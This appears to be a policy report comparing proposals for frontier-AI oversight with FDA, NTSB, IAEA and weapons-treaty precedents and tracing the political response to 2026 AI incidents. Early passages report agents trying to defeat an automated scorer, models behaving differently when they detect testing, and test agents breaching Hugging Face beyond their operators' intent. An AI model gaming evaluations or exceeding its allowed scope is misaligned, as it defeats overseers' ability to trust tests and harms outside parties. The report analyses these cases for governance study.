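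The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. The second assumption may be wrong for an AI model, which may pick up signs that somebody is testing it and behave differently. Drug trials don't have this problem. Patients' expectations can change the results, so researchers often avoid telling them whether they received the drug or a placebo, but the drug's chemistry doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

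OpenAI's agents came close to this in July 2026, when they spent days trying to defeat a scorer that they expected to check their work. This shows that how a model expects to be judged can affect what it does, though it does not prove that the agents would have behaved well when a regulator was watching and badly elsewhere.

Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, but this gets harder as models get better at detecting tests. They can also compare test results with records of real use, but those records are available only after people have started using the model.

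### What happens when the model changes?

A developer may alter a model many times after release, and its customers can train it further or connect it to new tools. Each change could affect the model's safety, as the new solvent did with sulfanilamide. But if every change needed new approval, as important changes to a drug do, developers would have to wait before fixing a security flaw.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that developers should tell the regulator in advance about the changes they foresee. The FDA has a similar approach to medical AI, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes and how it will test them. This suits a program that reads X-rays and will learn from more of them, but it is less useful for a frontier model, because the developer may not know which abilities further training will produce.

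### How has the FDA handled AI in medicine?

The FDA already regulates medical AI products, most of which have a much narrower purpose than a frontier model. If approval before sale were to work well for any kind of AI, medical AI would be a likely candidate.

*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. But 96 per cent of the devices went through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market and usually does not have to run the kind of trials that a new drug needs.

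Kim, a legal scholar, argues that this makes little sense for AI, because a program that learns from data can fail in ways that the older device could not. He mentions the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed patients in the 1980s after its maker reused software from an earlier model without fully checking that it suited the new machine. The Therac-25 did not use AI, but it shows the danger of assuming that a similar product is equally safe.

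The 96 per cent figure needs context, because most devices of any kind take the same route. By Kim's count, that route accounts for about 750 of roughly 950 device approvals each quarter. Even so, the FDA's experience is a warning to anyone designing a similar system for frontier models. If developers could win approval by showing that a new model resembled the last one, most would probably try, and an understaffed regulator would be tempted to agree.

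The US government has considered that route for AI in general. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a study by the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, suggested that the FDA's 510(k) notification system could offer lessons for regulating AI systems of limited risk. It acknowledged that even this could slow development.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports that the agency is considering a review based on competence. A device would have to meet set benchmarks and then have its performance confirmed in clinics. The FDA has not decided what standard to apply, but it might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a doctor of average ability.

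Comparing AI with doctors at least gives the regulator an end point. But medical examiners can assume that a candidate who answers hard questions also has common sense, and Watson's answer about Toronto suggests they should not assume this about a machine.

The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring appeals to regulators because the devices vary in their outputs and change over time. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Biomedicine* likewise centres its approach on repeated local checks after sale, and calls for special ways to evaluate language models. Kim doubts that this will protect patients, because the FDA has a poor record of spotting problems after sale and acting on them in time.

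The FDA's choices may owe as much to politics as to technology, so they aren't clear evidence that approval before sale doesn't work for medical AI. *The Fall of FDA Review* (2023), by Daniel Aaron, argues that companies have weakened the agency's reviews for years through the courts, Congress, the president and the agency's own leaders. Aaron finds this in reviews of drugs and food additives as well as devices, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Kim wants stronger tests, and suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or setting up a new FDA centre for it.

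### Why do some people still want approval?

Supporters can answer that drug testing was also primitive when Congress first required it. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor whose work the AI Now Institute cites, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. If developers could not release a model without evidence, they would probably spend more on learning how to produce it. This is a good argument for demanding evidence early, though researchers still might not find a reliable test for catastrophic risk.

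A veto also gives the regulator influence that fines don't. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company makes more of its profit from new products than from old ones, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA. Frontier AI developers should have an even stronger reason to stay on good terms with a regulator, because they release new models every few months. There are also very few of them, which Carpenter and Ezell suggest may make approval easier.

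The alternative to approval is to trust companies' voluntary promises. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* says that companies have already broken some of these, and quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who concluded that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies".

The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* opposes licensing on the grounds that it would bring technological stagnation. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI models produce speech, so requiring approval may be an unconstitutional "prior restraint", in which the government blocks speech before it occurs. It instead supports voluntary testing and early access for people who defend computer systems. The constitutional objection is strongest against a rule about what a chatbot may say and weaker against a rule about agents that can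 break into computers, because breaking in is an action.

### Permission to test

Even a strict rule on releases would not have covered some of the most serious incidents of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, and most ran on an unreleased prototype. CBS News noted in September that a hacking incident disclosed by Anthropic was the fourth of its kind. Some of the earlier ones also happened during tests.

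The closer parallel is the FDA's power to object to a drug trial in the 30 days before it begins. A regulator could similarly require an AI developer to state, before a dangerous test, which safeguards it will switch off, how it will isolate the agents, who will monitor them, and what will make the staff stop the test. If OpenAI had agreed with a regulator beforehand on when to stop, its staff would have found it harder to let the test continue after the first warning signs in June.

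This would also avoid some of the difficulty of choosing an end point. A regulator can check whether a test environment blocks outgoing connections without predicting everything a model might do in the world. The regulator could still miss a flaw, as OpenAI did, but its task would be much narrower than judging whether the model is safe.

Of the proposals, the Ada Lovelace Institute's notice of large training runs comes closest to this. The cancelled order and Warner's bill would both have based their deadlines on the release date, so the deadlines would never arrive if a developer kept a model for its own use.

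Enforcement would be harder for AI models than for drugs. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and usually a hospital, so many people outside the company know about it, whereas an AI company can run a test on its own computers without telling anyone. The regulator would need on-site inspectors, reports from employees, or help from evaluators working inside the company, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to have.

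Frontier developers also run far too many tests to wait 30 days for each one. It would be more practical to license the test environment, inspect it regularly, and require separate permission only for tests in which the developer switches off important safeguards.

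## Did a crisis create these institutions, and have the AI incidents of 2026 had that effect?

Congress gave the FDA its power over new drugs only after medicines had killed or injured people, and many people expect AI rules to come about the same way. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Sam Liccardo, a congressman from Silicon Valley, complained in September 2026 that Congress was waiting for documented harm before acting on AI, as it had with social media. Solender (2026) observed that week, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that the two American parties cooperate most often during crises.

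Political scientists have tested this idea, and found that disasters draw attention much more reliably than they change the law.

### When does a disaster lead to a new law?

In the late 1970s John Kingdon, an American political scientist, carried out 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government about health and transport policy. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three "streams" that develop largely independently:

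- Problems, which officials notice through statistics, complaints or a sudden crisis.
- Policies, which specialists draft and revise, often for years before anyone in power wants them.
- Politics, including elections, the public mood and who holds office.

Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a chance to bring problems, policies and politics together. A disaster or an election can open one. Windows usually close quickly, because attention moves on, nobody has a workable proposal ready, or people feel they have already dealt with the problem.

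Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the disasters themselves. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that either does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. It affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he followed congressional testimony and news coverage after four kinds of event and found quite different results among them.

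Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers pressed for better preparation. No comparable group of experts did so after hurricanes, and Congress therefore mostly discussed relief for victims.

The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island did little visible damage. Supporters of nuclear power could argue that the safety systems had worked, while opponents argued that the country had narrowly escaped a catastrophe.

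In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether laws passed after a disaster reflect anything people learned from it. Ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put airport security under a federal agency. That was extremely fast, but many of the ideas had been debated after earlier disasters, such as the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988.

### How well do the five precedents fit?

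| Change | One triggering event? | Was a plan ready? | How long did it take? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTSB, 1967 | No | Yes, as part of a plan for a Department of Transportation | Seven months from President Johnson's request to the law |
| Pilots' confidential reports to NASA, 1976 | Yes, the crash of TWA Flight 514 | Partly; United Airlines had its own internal scheme | 16 months |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes, the Cuban missile crisis | Yes, both governments had made proposals | Eight months to the agreement |
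| IAEA, 1957 | No; Eisenhower's offer of 1953 | An earlier plan had failed | Three and a half years from the offer |
| IAEA's Additional Protocol, 1997 | Yes, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme | No complete plan | Six years |
| Drug law of 1938 | Yes, Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes, but without approval before sale | Eight months |
| Drug law of 1962 | Yes, thalidomide | Yes, but mainly about prices | Under three months from the first big American news stories |

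The hotline fits the common story best, because the missile crisis gave both governments a reason to finish negotiations they had already begun.

The two drug laws also fit this pattern, though each crisis changed the bill as well as speeding it up. A bill already in Congress can be useful even if its contents are wrong for the crisis, because legislators can rewrite it faster than they can write a new one.

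The NTSB is a poor example of an institution created by a crisis. Air crashes had long given the government reason to employ investigators, but the board itself came out of a reorganisation of federal transport agencies. The IAEA came out of a diplomatic offer made eight years after the bombing of Hiroshima, although its most important reform did follow a shock.

### What has followed the incidents of July 2026?

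The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and unusual, it affected a particular company and its users, and OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it. The breach also suggested that worse incidents were possible, and several governance proposals were ready when it happened.

The oldest is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025, about ten months before the breach. It would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that refused to take part, or to hand over material such as its code or model weights, could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would use the test results to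 recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, but the bill would not require models to pass the tests.

The bill's list of "loss-of-control" scenarios includes a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did. In September 2026 the two senators asked for a vote and wrote that attacks by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

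Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broader plan on 4 June, a draft of nearly 270 pages described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft already required large developers to report critical safety incidents. The sponsors then split it into separate bills, because a single bill might have had to go through eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena found in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

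The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, submit to outside audits and report incidents. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from imposing new requirements in the same areas.

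Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. A report republished as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) gives the main terms:

- Developers of the most expensive commercial systems would have to keep the ability to shut them down.
- The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to reduce a system's abilities, limit access to it, suspend it or turn it off.
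- Companies would have to report certain incidents and preserve evidence, including model weights.
- Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

News coverage presented the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as a response to the breach, but the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July. The attack ended that day, and neither company had yet made it public.

That may explain a gap in the bill, which might not have applied to the breach. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and a reportable incident must happen outside "structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began during a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. The 1962 drug law had a similar flaw, since requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide.

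### A voluntary accord and a hearing

The quickest formal response came from the White House. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The first deadlines came in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

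The day after the signing, a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on "rogue AI". Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same liability as manufacturers of faulty products. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public information about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Blumenthal dismissed the accord, which the White House called "morally binding", because a company could decide it was no longer bound. The senators did not agree on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

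Blumenthal's objection is sound, but voluntary measures can still change what companies do. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators may receive source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. When METR helped investigate the July breach, it could not study how training had produced the agents' behaviour. Such access could allow that study if OpenAI grants enough of it.

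Nuclear companies did something similar within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates its members' plants. But a company that ignored the institute was still regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close its plant. No such regulator backs the AI accord, although the Trump administration has sometimes used other powers, such as export controls, to restrict access to a model.

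### What has become law?

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of these bills. An Associated Press story on WFTV in November, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, reported little action in Congress and no major push for safeguards from its Republican leaders. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, wanted his party to create a special committee on AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), published on 2 December, still described states as moving ahead without a comprehensive federal law. California and New York had passed their laws on frontier models before the July breach, so the breach can't have caused them.

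| Measure | Written before the breach became public? | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Not law; sponsors seeking a vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Largely, in the June draft | Not law; Trahan has revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Not law; Lieu wants a vote before January |
| White House accord | No earlier version published | In force, but voluntary |
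| SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | No | New proposals |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, which intends to investigate the causes of incidents and advise Congress. The caucus would rely on its members' contacts and have none of an accident board's legal powers. Trahan meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act to let states keep stricter laws, but Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

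The newest proposals seem to reflect the incidents more closely. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release, so the tests could cover an unreleased prototype. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders, which could cover a victim such as Hugging Face. By Birkland's test this looks like learning, though the bill is still only a draft.

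### Were the incidents too small, or too technical?

One explanation for the lack of a law is that nobody died. In late July, the Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that people were largely treating the breach as a "giant oopsie" that needed no new rules. The breach was also harder to understand than the poisoning of a child, because the agents' motives make sense only to someone who knows what an automated scorer is.

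Three Mile Island partly supports this reading, since it also left no obvious victims and each side could draw its own lesson from it. One person could see the breach of Hugging Face as proof that companies were losing control of their models, and another as a failed experiment that two companies had cleaned up together.

But a crisis can lead to a law or an agreement without doing great harm in the United States. Thalidomide did most of its harm in other countries, and the missile crisis led to the hotline without ending in war. Many deaths and a simple remedy are not always enough to produce a law. Nearly two years after the Potomac collision, congressional leaders had reached only an agreement in principle to require locator equipment.

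Senators cited the breach in their letter and held a hearing on it. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll from the November elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

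These polls don't isolate the effect of the breach. Many voters may have been thinking of data centres and electricity bills. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also warned publicly in September that AI could threaten human survival, and Solender traces much of that month's activity in Congress to them. Still, a lack of attention does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

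In Kingdon's terms, the problem was visible and the plans were ready, but the politics were unfavourable. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, although Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked him to cancel the recess. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in mid-September that the chance of action before the elections was almost gone. By contrast, both houses and the president supported the 1962 drug law.

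### Is it too early to judge?

By 4 December 2026, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the breach. The 1962 law took less time than that, but the 1938 law took eight months, the Oil Pollution Act 17 months and the IAEA's Additional Protocol six years, so it was too early to conclude that the AI incidents had failed to produce reform. The older intervals don't show that a law is coming, however, because they all come from cases in which reform happened.

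Waiting could also make legislation harder to pass, which the intervals don't show. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but they will need new hearings and votes while memories of July fade. The accord could also leave less time to pass a bill if legislators decide that outside auditors have dealt with the problem.

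The elections may matter more than the breach for AI legislation. Democrats won both houses and will take control in January. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised comprehensive legislation on AI. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes for agreement on catastrophic risks. If Congress passes a law in 2027, its timing might be a result of the elections, and much of its content might come from drafts written before July 2026.

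Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require there. Trump would still have to sign the bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. The parties also disagree among themselves. The Associated Press found in December that there was no consensus on the main ideas for a final bill, including whether federal rules should replace state ones.

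Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Even if Congress passed the draft unchanged in the spring of 2027, most of its rules would not begin until the autumn of 2028, more than two years after the breach.

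## Do the precedents look good only because failures were left out?

People cite the NTSB, the pilots' reporting system, the hotline, the IAEA and the FDA because they have a reputation for success. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome. Cases chosen because they succeeded cannot show how often such attempts succeed.

### What a list of successes can't show

Many scholars once studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico to learn why a few poor countries had industrialised so fast. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, so the scholars concluded that controlling labour helped an economy to grow. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, objected that slow-growing countries might have controlled labour just as tightly.

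Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1, for free unions and regular strikes, to 4, for banned or fully controlled unions or severe violence against workers. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In her much larger sample from across the developing world, it accounted for 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Geddes does not claim to have disproved the theory, since some other factor could be hiding a real effect, but the five successes alone could not have shown whether it was true.

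Another of Geddes's tests is relevant to the belief that crises create institutions. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that foreign military threats helped set off the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries that had the social structure Skocpol thought necessary for revolution. One revolution followed within 20 years of a serious military defeat, but seven other defeats led to no revolution, and two revolutions happened without a defeat. A table of crises that led to safety laws similarly omits crises that produced no such laws.

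A hand-picked list of four successes can provide almost no evidence of how often safety institutions succeed. Suppose that governments had founded 50 such institutions, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least four successes would still be about 99.4 per cent. If each had an 80 per cent chance, the figure would be almost exactly 100 per cent. An advocate could therefore almost certainly find four successes to cite at either success rate.

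Four institutions drawn at random would be much better evidence. If the success rate is 80 per cent, the chance that all four succeeded is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If the rate is 20 per cent, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. Four successes would therefore favour the higher rate by 256 to 1. For five institutions, as in this report, the ratio would be 1,024 to 1.

Real advocates fall between these extremes, because they mention some failures. Suppose they are a tenth as likely to cite any given failure as any given success. About 71 per cent of the cases they cite will then be successes if the success rate is 20 per cent, compared with 98 per cent at the higher rate. Four cited successes therefore favour the higher rate by only about 3.5 to 1.

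Nobody knows how many institutions there have been, but there have certainly been more than five. Röhrlich notes that since the founding of the International Telegraph Union in 1865, every major new technology, from civil aviation to stem cells, has led to calls for new international laws and organisations.

The date a history ends can also bias its conclusions. The economist Albert Hirschman argued from Chile's experience that political groups would eventually learn to control inflation. His figures ended in 1961, after two unusually good years, and Geddes shows that high inflation soon returned. Similarly, an observer in 1988 could have praised both the IAEA's inspections in Iraq and the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. By 1992 the world had learned that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme and the Soviet Union a large secret biological weapons programme.

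The word "success" is also ambiguous. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a 1996 article by David Collier and James Mahoney, warns that misunderstandings about the outcome under study can stall debates about selection bias. The hotline succeeded if its purpose was to deliver messages quickly, but nobody can say whether it prevented a war.

### Forty-three studies of one history

Hatz's review shows how scholars of AI choose lessons from nuclear history. It covers 43 English-language works, which she found by searching academic databases and the web for artificial intelligence combined with terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA", and by following up references. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing agreements to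 particular uses of AI.

These rules suit a review of lessons, but they may have excluded scholars who studied nuclear history and found few lessons in it. We therefore can't use the review to estimate how often the comparison is useful.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Secrecy is the main dispute. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success when he tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project, and concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.
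- **Security and strategy.** Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. Jeffrey Ding finds that rivals need more trust to share complex safety technology, because explaining it can expose secrets.
- **International institutions.** Many works discuss the IAEA, but few want an exact copy. Several would combine features of different bodies.
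- **Safety rules within one country.** Common recommendations include a single outside regulator with its own experts, and a duty on developers to show that certain risks stay below a set level. One work looks at nuclear liability law, which makes the operator of a plant responsible for accidents and often requires insurance.

Hatz describes the works in the last group as quite optimistic that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. They are also the most exposed to selection on the outcome, because "proven" frameworks are the ones that survived. The 43 works provide less evidence than 43 independent studies would, since they all study the same nuclear history. If that history turned out well partly by luck, they would all share the resulting error.

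Hatz also noticed that earlier works looked mostly at the 1940s, when the bomb was new, while more recent ones looked mostly at inspections and treaties. She suggests that AI may be developing so fast that the most relevant comparison changes before researchers have finished studying the last one. That is plausible, but scholars may also be picking whichever episode matches the policy under debate at the time.

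### How do people choose their precedents?

Political scientists have studied this question mostly in decisions about war. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to examine why the United States went to war in Vietnam in 1965. American officials kept returning to three earlier events: the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia; the Korean War; and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong argues that officials used these comparisons to define the problem, judge what was at stake and predict which options would work, and not just to defend decisions they had already made.

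Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, thinks that politicians since 2001 have increasingly chosen comparisons to justify a policy. He also reports Robert Jervis's view that politicians more readily recall events they lived through, events that marked their generation, and the last war. These habits don't produce a random sample, so even a sincere official is likely to start with a biased list of precedents. An official thinking about AI accidents will probably remember the NTSB before any less famous board, because its investigators appear on television after every big air crash.

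Famous disasters can mislead as easily as famous successes. In early 1976 a new influenza virus killed a young soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, recalls that 1918 was prominent in officials' minds when they decided to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but no pandemic came, and the government stopped the campaign in December after reports linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness. The 1918 pandemic was a poor guide because it was the worst influenza pandemic on record, and most new flu viruses that infect a few people spread no further.

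The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a simple defence in their book *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before deciding anything, officials should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are only presuming. Then they should list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs. In 1976 officials knew that the viruses were similar, but they could only presume that the new one would spread as the old one had.

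Comparisons between AI and other things are often implicit. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon, a pollutant and the new electricity. He points out that a proposal for an AI version of the IAEA or of CERN, the European physics laboratory, implicitly makes a claim about what AI resembles. Calling AI a "product" suggests product safety law, which may overlook dangers that arise while a developer is still building a model.

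The choice of words probably has only a limited effect on opinion. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read about a virus were more favourable to policies modelled on public health, but most still preferred tougher policing.

Avoiding analogies altogether is hard. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that existing AI policy models fail because they rely on comparisons that treat AI as an instrument, and proposes treating it as an actor in society. This is also an analogy, as the title shows. Maas advises remembering that several comparisons are always possible and that each favours a different set of rules.

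### Three institutions that advocates seldom cite

The seven preconditions also came from studying successful institutions, so they have the weakness Geddes describes. If failed institutions met them too, the checklist would not distinguish successes from failures. Three less celebrated cases offer a rough test.

The **Biological Weapons Convention**, which took effect in 1975, bans governments from making or keeping biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

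The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists believed the Soviet account. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Two years later a team of American and Russian researchers showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

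Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. The treaty's support office has had only three or four staff for most of its existence. Only Russia has used the treaty's procedure for complaints to the Security Council. In 2022 it accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with Russia.

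The treaty probably strengthened the taboo against these weapons and may have kept some governments from starting a programme. But it had no inspectors, and even if it had, they would have had nothing useful to count. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one small vial, so no quantity is small enough to ignore. Model weights raise a similar difficulty, because one stolen copy can be duplicated any number of times.

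The treaty against chemical weapons is a useful comparison because it does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and by July 2023 the OPCW had verified that all of them had been destroyed. Inspectors could measure those stocks, and chemical agents do not reproduce.

The organisation has done much worse with governments that hide weapons or use them. Besides its trouble with Syria, Wasil describes the "challenge inspection", which can begin within 12 hours of a notice but which no member requested in the treaty's first 25 years. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, but when Wasil wrote that November, the OPCW had not officially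 investigated the allegations.

The **US Chemical Safety Board** is a closer precedent for an AI board than the NTSB itself, because Congress created it in 1990 by copying the NTSB for another industry. Congress gave it five members, no power to make rules, and the job of finding the causes of accidents and recommending changes. Arnold and Llerena point out that investigators with legal powers arrive after an explosion at an American chemical plant. Many of those investigators come from this board.

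The board can determine what causes accidents. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, all of them in or near temporary office trailers. The board traced the accident to failures at every level of the company, and the industry adopted a new standard on where to put trailers.

The board has been less successful when a government agency had to act. In 2006 it reported that combustible dust fires and explosions had killed 119 workers since 1980, and asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write a rule for factories. Fifteen months later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. OSHA began work on a rule in 2009, dropped it in 2017, and has never issued a general rule on combustible dust.

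The board's history has been just as difficult. It had no money for years, so it did not start work until 1998. Its chairman resigned in 2015 under pressure from both parties over his management. From 2020 it had one member instead of five for more than a year, while unfinished investigations piled up. President Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed abolishing the board, but Congress kept funding it. His second administration proposed abolishing it again in 2025. The board's budget is about a tenth of the NTSB's.

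| Institution | Preconditions largely met | Preconditions missing or weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None clearly | Something to count; visible failures; someone with power who acts |
| OPCW | Something to count; a fix, since stocks can be destroyed; benefits for members | Few actors; someone with power who acts |
| Chemical Safety Board | Causes can be established; a fix is available; failures are visible | Someone with power who acts |

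Of these precedents, the two weapons treaties come closest to a controlled comparison. Both ban a whole class of weapons and have almost the same members, but only chemical stocks can be counted, and inspectors have achieved the most with chemical weapons. This supports the fourth item on the checklist, although the treaties differ in other ways, including how willing members are to pay for inspectors.

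The evidence for the sixth condition, someone with power who acts, is more mixed. All three institutions lacked it to some degree, but so did the NTSB during its long wait for locator equipment. This condition seems to better explain how much an institution achieves than whether it survives. The Chemical Safety Board's empty seats and threatened budget also suggest an eighth condition, steady money and staff.

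### Copies in the same field and in a new one

Anything built for AI would be a copy, so the record of earlier copies matters more than the record of the originals. Several copies besides the Chemical Safety Board have had trouble. The Cyber Safety Review Board lasted only a few years, voluntary reporting in American hospitals missed many incidents, and China has often not answered the crisis lines it shares with the United States.

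But copying has also worked very well in some places. Dozens of countries have boards that investigate air accidents, and nearly every rich country requires official approval before a company may sell a new drug. These copies dealt with the same danger in another country. A French aeroplane leaves the same kind of wreckage as an American one, and a clinical trial works the same way in Japan, so most of the preconditions still held. The troubled copies mostly applied an institution to a new danger or a new pair of rivals, where some of its preconditions were missing.

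This pattern also comes from memorable examples, and it has exceptions. The OPCW, for example, borrowed inspection for chemical rather than nuclear weapons and oversaw the destruction of enormous stocks. Still, the pattern is a reason to treat the worldwide spread of drug regulation as weak evidence that approval would work for AI.

### What can advocates reply?

Some of the papers do study failures. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the Baruch Plan attributes its collapse to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Wasil chose Iran, Syria and Russia because they had tested the inspectorates.

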